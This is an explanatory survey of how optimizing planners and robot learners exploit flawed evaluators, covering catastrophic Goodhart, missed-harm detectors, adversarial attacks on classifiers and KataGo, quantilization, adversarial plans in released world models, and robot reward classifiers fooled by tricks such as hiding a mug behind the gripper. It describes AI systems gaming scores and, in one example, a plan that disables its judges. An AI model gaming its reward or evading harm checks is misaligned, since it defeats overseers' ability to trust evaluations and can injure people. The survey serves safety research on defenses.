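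When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities, such as financial returns, is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

In the table below, true values are normally distributed throughout. In the last column, the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. The figures are approximate averages.

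| Plans compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a little search finds better plans, but the gain disappears as the search expands. The highest-scoring plan among a million usually scores above 100. True values drawn from a bell curve cannot contribute much to such a score, so nearly all of it is error, which is unrelated to whether the plan is good.

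Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted plans instead grows without bound.

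"Catastrophic" here means that optimizing works only as well as picking a plan at random, and a random plan may be harmless. The outcome is worse than random only if large errors occur mainly on bad plans. They do in Turner and Baker's examples, where a plan that disables its judges is both overrated and terrible.

Selecting plans for high scores can also fail when the evaluator's errors have light tails, if those errors depend on true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal, and the evaluator is perfectly accurate for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre plans in between, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans, and the true value of accepted plans tends to zero. A detector that is reliable on clear cases and noisy on ambiguous ones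 resembles this example.

Heavy tails also make it less effective to keep an AI close to familiar behavior. Developers of language models often penalize a trained model for its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Training could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would add at least 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If training instead raised the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000, the average score would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed, the divergence needed for the same gain would rise as the target error grew. Because KL divergence is an average, penalizing it can still allow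 a model whose behavior is almost always ordinary and very rarely extreme.

Whether real detectors have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text by how much people would like it. On text written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked light-tailed. A search guided by the model's gradients found a sequence that scored about 2.2, which is not extreme compared with the average of 0.3 for ordinary output, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also suspect that error and quality are dependent in practice, which would explain why other researchers have seen quality fall as language models optimize such scores.

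### A penalty only has to be avoided

The planner chooses the plan with the highest diamond score. Under a harm penalty, a plan only needs a harm score as low as that of an ordinary safe plan. If the lowest possible score is zero, an error larger than needed to reach zero gains the planner nothing, so the tails of the error distribution hardly matter. The danger is a harmful plan that the detector scores as safe and that also does well on the task. LeCun's list of drives contains both kinds of objective. Sharing people's joy is a score to maximize, like diamonds, and avoiding their pain is a penalty.

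Suppose a planner compares 1,000,000 plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and every harmful plan beats every safe plan on the task. The detector rejects the harmful plans it recognizes, but it misses each one independently with probability 0.1 percent. On average it lets 10 through. The planner picks a harmful plan unless the detector catches all 10,000, so the probability of a harmful choice is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

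A detector that correctly classifies 99.9 percent of harmful plans therefore fails almost every time. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| None | 99.995% |
| The planner compares only 1,000 plans, drawn at random | 1% |
| The detector misses one harmful plan in a million | 1% |
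| Only 100 of the harmful plans beat the safe ones | 10% |
| Harmful plans do no better on the task than safe ones | 0.001% |
| Harmful plans come in 100 types, and the detector misses or catches each type as a whole | 10% |
| All harmful plans are of one type | 0.1% |

The assumption that harmful plans score higher than safe ones has the largest effect. Without it, one of the ten missed plans would almost never score highest, because there are 990,000 safe ones. But engineers add a harm rule because some harmful plans would otherwise score highest, such as the soup-carrying robot's route over the child's head. Such shortcuts are common. In practice, the number of harmful plans that outscore every safe one is probably above zero but well below 10,000.

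Correlated errors are less reassuring than they look in the table. They look reassuring because an average of ten misses can mean ten in every decision or 10,000 in one decision out of a thousand, but a detector that misses an entire type of harm will keep missing it. If that type is scalding, the robot may choose a scalding plan every evening until someone notices. Correlation also makes a second detector less useful. Two detectors with independent misses would together let through one harmful plan in a million, which brings the probability that the planner picks a harmful plan down to 1 percent. If the second misses half of what the first misses, five harmful plans still get through on average, and the planner picks one of them more than 99 percent of the time.

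The example also treats the million plans as a fixed sample, but nobody measured the 0.1 percent miss rate on the plans a gradient-based planner ends up with. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, a miss rate measured on ordinary scenes may be far too low for inputs selected by a search.

### How robust learned detectors are

Both calculations take the errors as given, but Turner predicts that engineers will be unable to remove enough of them. The longest record of attempts to remove such errors comes from image classifiers. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the right labels.

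*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 classifiers trained in this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust classifier labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. The robust classifier's accuracy falls to 75.28 percent under a standard attack that can shift every color value by up to about 3 percent of its range. A decade of work has made attacks much harder, but the most robust classifier still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack, and the defense lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the 30 robust models average 73 percent on unaltered images and 47 percent under a weaker attack.

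An experiment by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, comes closer to what a planner can do than tiny pixel changes do. They searched through the inputs of an image generator, so every candidate was a picture the generator could produce. The search assigned two robust classifiers different labels, for example "lion" and "race car", and looked for a picture that each classifier would confidently give its assigned label. It needed no gradients; in each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates, kept what worked, and sampled near it. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures.

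People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. This is partly due to the design: when two classifiers disagree about every picture and there are only two labels, exactly one of them matches each person's choice, so their average has to be 50 percent. It is more informative that none of the four consistently matched people's choices.

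Reznik and colleagues also ran 17 other robust classifiers, which had played no part in the search, on the same pictures. These classifiers agreed with people 67 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent agreement between people. A second detector that the planner does not search against would thus catch some of the first detector's errors, though fewer than a person would.

Go programs are a harder test of Turner's premise because their developers train them to resist an opponent. They also combine a learned evaluator with search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that an adversary beat KataGo, a superhuman program, in 97 percent of games after training with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a circular group of stones that it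 fails to defend. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack can succeed when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move, and that one of the researchers learned to play it by hand.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to the training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games. After KataGo was trained on more data from the attackers, a new adversary that used a larger circular group beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The falling win rates suggest that each repair blocked some attacks but not all. This supports Byrnes's doubt about patching failures one at a time, although later versions may have improved.

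These results show that determined attackers beat the best learned evaluators in two well-studied areas, but not that every planner would. Training the Go adversary took far more computing power than a household robot uses to choose a route. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20 percent chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it never would be. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which allows for small errors. A harm detector would likewise be good enough if the planner used up its available computing power before finding a serious mistake.

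### Agents that do not maximize an evaluator

Turner proposes that we stop building planners that maximize an evaluator, so that nobody needs a perfectly robust evaluator. He compares two imaginary children, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and another who wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first child gets smarter, he notices that his mother's ratings also rise for irrelevant reasons, such as her crush on the gym teacher, and starts to exploit this. The second child has no reason to do so, because it wouldn't get any work done.

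Turner does not object to comparing plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but he isn't searching for whatever plan would get the highest rating. The problem arises when an agent mainly or only pursues a high rating. An agent that pursues diamonds themselves, and knows that its judgment is fallible, has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it. Turner accepts that such an agent can still make serious mistakes. In an example from a reader, the second child reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. The child misjudges this plan without having searched for one that would fool him.

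Byrnes objected that the argument really targets simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. He also thought that Turner's alternative hides the conflict. An AI that pursues diamonds relies on its own learned concept of a diamond. If that concept differs from the programmer's, the AI may produce something that it counts as a diamond and the programmer doesn't. The programmer would see this as a loophole, like the one the maximizer found. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the qualification about the "main or only" thing an agent pursues.

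Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the process of giving the second child his values can also go wrong. The child might come to value difficult work instead, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer might train an AI to pursue pictures of diamonds by rewarding it for putting one in front of the camera. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because it matters how the agent came up with them.

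Shah was also more hopeful about evaluators. A plan to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond is hard to judge on its own, but an evaluator could also see the reasoning that produced it. The evaluator would only have to be good enough that the planner could not exploit its remaining errors. Turner replied that somewhat wrong values can still lead to mostly good behavior, but a single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that searches for the highest rating.

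Turner is right that the direction of the search matters. In the missed-harm example, an agent that used the same detector but picked at random among the plans the detector allowed would choose a harmful one about once in 100,000 decisions. Shah is right that Turner's alternative depends on a training process nobody has shown to be reliable. LeCun's planner by definition searches for the lowest output of its fixed objective module, so an engineer who followed Turner's advice would also have to build a different kind of agent.

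### Capped scores and quantilization

Engineers can keep the evaluator and weaken the maximization, for example by capping the score. Suppose every score above 3 counts as 3, and the planner chooses at random among the plans that reach the cap. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier table, the chosen plan is worth about 0.9 on average, whether the planner compares a thousand plans or a million. Without the cap, the highest-scoring of a million plans is worth 0.03. When errors are normal, the cap lowers the chosen plan's value from 3.4 to 1.8.

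Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can misrepresent the goal. A stock-trading program with capped rewards would score a ruinous loss the same as a large one. Turner and Baker doubt the method because, in a huge plan space, many bad plans may also reach the cap. A cap also doesn't help with missed harm, because a harm score between 0 and 1 is already bounded.

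Quantilization limits the search itself. The designer chooses a base distribution, meaning a source of ordinary plans such as recordings of what people do in similar situations. The agent ranks plans from this source by score and then picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1 percent. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which gives a simple guarantee:

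P(harmful choice) ≤ P(harmful plan in the base distribution) / q

The guarantee holds whatever errors the evaluator makes. In the missed-harm example, about 990,000 plans remain after the detector rejects the harmful ones it recognizes, and 10 of these are harmful. Even if all 10 are among the 9,900 plans in the top 1 percent, the agent has only about a 0.1 percent chance of picking one, whereas the maximizing planner picks one almost every time. Over 1,000 such decisions, though, the agent has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one harmful choice.

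A smaller q allows more ambitious plans and weakens the guarantee in proportion, but the plans may not even be better. With the heavy-tailed errors, the top 1 percent of plans are worth about 0.6 on average, and as q shrinks toward zero, the average value of the top plans falls back to that of an ordinary plan, by the same theorem Kwa and colleagues prove for thresholds.

Turner and Baker point out that how well this works then depends on the base distribution. If the base is random motor commands, nearly every plan is useless, and even the top 1 percent won't get the soup to the table. Recordings of careful people carrying soup are a much better base, because few of them carry a pan over a child. But an agent that samples from the top 1 percent of human plans can do only roughly what a skilled person might do on a good day.

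The designer also has to apply the limit to whole plans. If a robot instead picks each of its twenty movements from the top tenth of ordinary movements, each movement can become ten times as likely. A complete plan can then become 10²⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

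## Planners that search inside released world models

Several research groups have released world models, so researchers can now measure whether a longer search finds better plans or only plans that score better. Most of the evidence comes from three models, all of which LeCun co-authored. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used DINOv2, the image model from LeCun's slides, as a frozen encoder and trained only a predictor, which computes the next latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built LeWM by training a much smaller encoder and its predictor together, and kept both fixed during planning. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared encoders, training methods and planners, and combined the best choices in a third model, JEPA-WM.

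### From a goal image to a plan

The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the desired result, such as a cube at a certain spot on a table. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into latent states. DINO-WM describes an image with about 75,000 numbers and LeWM with 192. The planner then proposes a sequence of actions, and the predictor computes the resulting latent states one after another. The cost is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal state:

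C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted state after H steps. In LeWM, H is 5 and each step covers a block of five small actions, so a plan contains 25 actions. This is the earlier formula for J with a task cost and no harm detector.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is the most common way to revise the actions. It starts with a bell curve for each action and draws, say, 300 complete sequences. It keeps the 30 with the best scores, sets each curve's mean and spread to match them, and draws 300 more. After 30 iterations it has tried 9,000 sequences, and it returns the final means as its plan.

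Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a similar method. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−C/τ), where C is the candidate's cost and τ is a number the designer chooses, and centers the next round on the weighted average. A smaller τ gives the lowest-cost candidates more of the total weight.

A gradient-based planner starts from a random sequence and repeatedly adjusts every action:

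a_t ← a_t − η × ∂C/∂a_t

The step size η sets how much each update changes the actions. Gradient descent takes far fewer rollouts (simulated runs through the world model) than CEM, but early results were poor. When Zhou and colleagues allowed only one search per problem in PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze, CEM solved 80 percent of the problems and gradient descent solved 22 percent. Terver and colleagues also recommend CEM, both for simulated navigation and for real robot arms.

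### Success after each iteration

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every iteration of a single search, using the same starting point. They then compared the cost the world model had predicted with the cost the same formula gave for an image of where the simulation actually ended.

Success fell most with DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. CEM's plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39 percent after 30, and 28 percent after 60. Between iterations 11 and 30, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success with LeWM peaked at 68 percent and ended at 64. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, it fell from 80 to 77 percent.

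Stopping early helps only partly, because plans for different problems go wrong at different iterations. On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems (82 percent), but no single iteration did better than 56 percent. Adding candidates doesn't prevent these failures either. With 900 per iteration instead of 300, final success was 45 percent on Wall and 59 percent on Cube. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) similarly reports that with anywhere from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan, CEM never got above 68 percent on Cube or 76 percent on Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to match a target pose.

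The optimizer's curse explains why the damage comes late. Early candidates differ greatly in real quality, so the predicted cost ranks them fairly well. Later candidates are more alike, and the differences between their scores are increasingly due to error. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from the same iteration. On average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at iteration 10, but only 44 percent did at iteration 20. If the errors are independent of the true cost, their standard deviation grew from about 0.4 to about 1.1 times that of the true cost.

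### Adversarial rates for thirteen combinations

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues take the problems that a planner solves at some iteration and compute the share that its final plan fails to solve. They call this share the adversarial rate.

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
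| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
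| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. DINO-WM has the highest rates in the table and also the only two zeros, so a model that is safe to search on one task may not be on another. The kind of task doesn't predict the rate either, since Wall and TwoRoom have different rates though both involve a door between two rooms. Each zero comes from about 50 problems, too few to rule out a true rate of several percent.

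The measure probably overstates the problem a little, because a borderline plan can succeed at one iteration and fail at the next by chance. But on 82 Wall and Cube problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one, and the world model gave the failed plan the lower cost every time.

### Mislabeled positions in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures of DINO-WM on Wall to an error in the published training data. The model receives both images and the agent's recorded position. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so its predicted position changes by only half the real amount. If the goal is 10 units away, actions adding up to 5 would reach it, but a planner using only the predicted position would choose actions adding up to 10 and move the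 agent 20 units.

Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate of CEM from 52 to 5 percent and raised its success rate from 39 to 82 percent. Fine-tuning on the original labels had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the corrections, not the additional training.

The 52 percent figure therefore comes mostly from a data error and is weak evidence of how often a typical world model would fail. Still, the model had passed the usual prediction accuracy test, and the planner exploited an error that this test had missed. Human labels for harm will also contain systematic mistakes. Tian and colleagues report no comparable data error for Cube or Reacher, where CEM's adversarial rates were 16 and 47 percent.

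Better average accuracy does not necessarily reduce the problem. When Tian and colleagues recalibrated LeWM's normalization layers for TwoRoom, its validation error fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 percent. That increase amounts to only a few planning problems, so it may be due to chance.

### Attempts to recognize a bad plan

Some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried limiting every action to the training range. On Wall the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 percent, and success rose to 52 percent. On TwoRoom the rate fell from 7 to 1 percent, but success dropped from 77 to 70 percent, since the limit also excluded useful actions. On Cube the rate stayed at 16 percent. Only 3 percent of the actions there had been out of range, and most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence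 that the model mispredicted.

They then looked for a score that could separate failing plans from successful ones. In the next table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
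| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

This weakens the case for penalizing unfamiliar situations, an idea that LeCun suggests in his slides and Byrnes doubts. The planner chose these plans because their predicted final states look like the goal, which is a familiar scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. The real outcome is unfamiliar, but the planner doesn't see it until it has acted. A novelty score might do better if the planner also had to minimize it throughout the search, but these results give little reason to expect it to help much.

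### The round-trip check

An adversarial plan, unlike an altered photograph, includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues use this to check whether the actions and the prediction are consistent. They train a small network on recorded data to estimate the action between two successive latent states. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and the same five actions in a different order may lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum.

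During the search, the network reads these sums from the predicted states, and the planner pays a penalty r when they differ from the planned actions:

new cost = C + λ × r, where r is the average of (sum read back − planned sum)²

Suppose a plan calls for moving a total of 10 units to the right, but the two predicted states look like the start and end of a 4-unit move. The penalty for that step is 36. If the plan calls for 5 units and the predicted states suggest 5.2, the penalty is 0.04.

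With this check, success after 30 iterations of CEM rose from 39 to 76 percent on Wall and from 64 to 79 percent on Cube. The world model needed no retraining, and planning took at most 3.1 percent longer. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, success rose from 56 to 94 percent. A common alternative is to train several predictors and penalize plans on which they disagree. This method reached only 61 percent success on Wall with CEM, perhaps because the predictors share some mistakes.

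The check helps less where its assumption fails. On Reacher, where the effects of successive joint torques don't simply add up, success rose only from 37 to 41 percent. The check can also hurt planners that already work. Success fell from 100 to 92 percent for DINO-WM on PointMaze and from 67 to 52 percent for JEPA-WM on Push-T. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a planner's adversarial rate first and adding the check only if the rate is high.

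The check is also a learned network, and the planner now searches for plans that satisfy both networks. On Wall, a longer search again made the plans worse. Doubling it to 60 iterations lowered success with the check from 76 to 65 percent, still far above the 28 percent without the check. On Cube, the longer search did not lower success.

### Why gradient planners go wrong sooner

Agrawal and colleagues compared a gradient-based planner with CEM on 50 PointMaze problems. They tracked the model-simulator gap, the true distance to the goal minus the predicted distance. The gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance without bringing the agent closer to the goal, so the gap kept growing. CEM reduced both distances, and its gap stayed close to zero.

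Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, give a simple reason why gradients are risky. Write the predicted cost as the true cost minus an error ε, so that a large ε means the model is too optimistic. The direction in which the planner moves the actions is then

−∇C_predicted = −∇C_true + ∇ε

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases the prediction error. Even a small error can have a steep slope, and training a model to predict the next state does not limit that slope.

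In a test on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the error after execution, meaning the squared latent distance to the current subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps and was 23.4 after 90. Over the 90 steps, the amount by which the model underestimated this error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the same frozen model eight plans at a time and checked whether the plan with the lowest predicted error was the best one. When the plans came from recorded behavior, the model picked the best one 27 percent of the time, about twice the chance rate of 12.5 percent. When they came from long gradient searches, it picked the best one 12 percent of the time. Testing the model only on recorded plans would therefore overstate how well it judges the plans a planner produces.

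Liu and colleagues therefore let a network trained on recorded behavior propose the plans and use the world model mainly to choose among them. This raised success in the maze from 68 to 79 percent. Adding five short gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised it to 89 percent. The method resembles quantilization, because picking the best of N proposals makes any plan at most N times as likely as it would be with a single proposal.

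### Retraining the world model

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of making the world model itself harder to exploit. The first was to retrain it on the planner's own mistakes. They ran the gradient-based planner, carried out its plans in a simulator, recorded what really happened, and added these recordings to the training data. The second was adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they looked for the small change to the latent state z and the action a that would most increase the prediction error, and then trained the predictor f to give the right answer anyway:

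minimize, over the weights of f, the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z_next‖²

The maximum is over small changes δ_z and δ_a. Agrawal and colleagues find them with a single gradient step to save compute, using the method Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Retrained on the planner's mistakes | Adversarially trained | CEM, original model |
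|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Each figure is a success rate over 50 problems, with replanning after every step, so differences of a few points mean little. Adversarial training clearly helped, and it let the gradient-based planner match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. It has a drawback in principle, because slightly different actions lead to slightly different states, and the training makes the predictor ignore that difference. In practice, large changes to the latent state made planning worse.

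Retraining on the planner's mistakes is the more obvious remedy, so its failure on two of three tasks is surprising. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the cost surface, meaning how the predicted cost varies with the actions. Before retraining, this surface was full of small dips where a gradient search gets stuck, and the additional data left it almost as rough. Adversarial training smoothed it and narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator. They conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning reliable. That may be too strong, since they made only one training pass over at most 6,000 new recordings. But the result fits Byrnes's doubt that engineers can remove such failures by patching the ones they find.

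### Why CEM looked robust on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues describe CEM as more robust to model error, which seems to conflict with the 52 percent that Tian and colleagues found. But Agrawal and colleagues measured CEM's gap only on PointMaze, where the two studies agree. In Tian and colleagues' test, CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the 50 PointMaze problems it had solved. For Wall, Agrawal and colleagues report only success with replanning, which can be high even if many single searches fail.

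The shape of the errors may explain the difference between the tasks. CEM draws random candidates and averages the best 30, so it is unlikely to find, or stay in, a tiny region of action space where the prediction is wrong. A gradient-based planner can follow the slope into such a region. The mislabeled positions on Wall cause an error that affects every large movement in the same direction. Random sampling finds this broad error easily, and averaging doesn't remove it. If this explanation is right, CEM protects against narrow errors but not against systematic ones, such as those of a harm detector trained without examples of a certain kind of injury.

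### Failures of prediction

None of these experiments includes a harm detector. The cost is a fixed formula, and the encoder does not change during planning. When Tian and colleagues applied the encoder and cost to the image of where a failed plan really ended, the cost was generally high, as it should have been. The error therefore lay in the predicted states used during planning. This is the level-pan failure from the soup example, which even a perfect harm detector would not have prevented. A flawed detector would give the planner a second source of errors to exploit, which these experiments don't measure.

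They also don't show that the encoders are robust. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) study an outside attacker who makes small changes to the camera image. These changes can make the encoder output the latent state of an entirely different scene. Rathbun and colleagues prove that if the two scenes should lead to different outcomes, no predictor can then be right about both, even after adversarial training. A planner can't edit pixels, but a frozen encoder remains vulnerable to anyone who can.

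### Replanning and irreversible harm

Replanning from a new camera image corrects many prediction errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it raised DINO-WM's success on Wall from 74 to 96 percent. Tian and colleagues followed the released procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 iterations, before most of the damage occurs. The first plan solved 54 percent of the problems, and a second plan raised the total to 88 percent. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 percent, or to 81 percent with the round-trip check.

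Replanning also has to be fast enough. A CEM search with DINO-WM took 53 seconds on one graphics processor with only 100 candidates and 10 iterations. A child can cross a kitchen several times in that time. LeWM plans in under a second.

In all of these tasks, the agent only has to reach a goal, so a bad plan usually just wastes time. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, LeWM's final plan drops the cube far from its target. The arm may be able to pick up the cube and plan again from a new camera image, but replanning would not repair a broken glass or undo a burn.

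Replanning adds to the risk of irreversible harm, because every new search is another chance to find an adversarial plan. Suppose one search in 10,000 leads to an irreversible injury before the next image arrives. A robot that replans once a second for ten minutes runs 600 searches and has about a 6 percent chance of injuring someone. Tian and colleagues' test carries out the plans that fail, so engineers would have to find such plans in a simulator before the robot is near people.

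## Robots that use learned classifiers of success and failure

The planners in the released world models failed because the models predicted outcomes that never happened. A robot that learns by trial and error can't exploit such predictions because it is scored on what the camera shows, so if it scores high after failing the task, the detector is wrong. These robots usually learn by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, to earn more reward.

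### A success classifier as the reward

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for robot learning, give a common formula. A classifier takes the camera image s and outputs the probability that it shows the finished task. The reward is

r(s) = log p(success | s)

An image with a success probability of 0.9 earns a reward of −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 earns −6.9. The reward often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to finishing, which guides the policy before its first success.

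The classifier learns from photographs of success and failure that people supply in advance. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a policy can reach states unlike any in the photographs, and the classifier may mistake these states for success. To rule this out, people would need to supply photographs of failures that cover every state the robot could reach.

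### Relabeling visited states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy, VICE, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. The user supplies only examples of success. The robot acts for a while, and the algorithm labels every state the robot visited as "failure" and adds it to the training set. The algorithm then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set, trains the policy against the new classifier, and repeats the cycle.

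Labeling the states the robot visits as failures mislabels real successes too, but these can still score higher than states that only fool the classifier. A well-trained classifier outputs roughly the share of successes among training examples that look alike. A mug that is really on the coaster appears both in the user's photographs and among the visited states, so it might score about 0.5. If the robot instead fools the classifier by hiding the mug behind its gripper, that image appears only among the failures, and its score falls toward zero. The policy then earns more reward by moving the mug onto the coaster.

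VICE can need thousands of success examples, so Singh and colleagues had the robot also ask a person for labels. At regular intervals, it shows the person the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether it shows success. This worked better than the common approach of asking about the images the classifier is least sure of. The policy steers the robot toward high-scoring images, so mistakes on those images do the most damage.

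They tested four versions on a real robot arm, with 10 trials per task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method needed 80 success photographs per task, between 25 and 75 answers, and at most about four hours of practice. Exploitation may not explain all of the fixed classifier's zeros, because weak guidance can also cause failure. In a simulated door-opening task, an accurate reward given only on completion failed in nearly every run.

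VICE works by retraining its classifier in every round instead of keeping it fixed, much like the design that retrains the harm detector along with the encoder. The user's examples stay the same, but the classifier's weights change. Engineers could freeze the classifier after training, but training would have corrected it only on states this policy had visited, and a different policy might find other errors.

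The remedy is also harder to apply to harm, because a robot has to reach a state that fools the detector before anyone can label that state. This wastes only a few seconds if the robot is moving a mug, but if the state is a scalded child, the injury has already happened by the time someone labels it.

### Robot rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still train one classifier per task but limit how much the policy gains from a high score. In *PAKT* (2026), which covers assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module, the reward is 1 if the classifier's success probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Raising the probability from 0.86 to 0.99 does not increase the reward, but a failure that wrongly scores 0.86 still gets the full reward. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge videos of a robot. The model's yes-or-no answers labeled too many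 failures as successes. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors.

Other researchers want a single reward model that can judge many tasks from written instructions. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 methods of this general kind. General-purpose models that aren't specialized for judging robot tasks have been easy to exploit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which the reward predicted by a vision-language model rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini models failed mainly in this way, while its own specialized model more often gave a signal too weak to learn from. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

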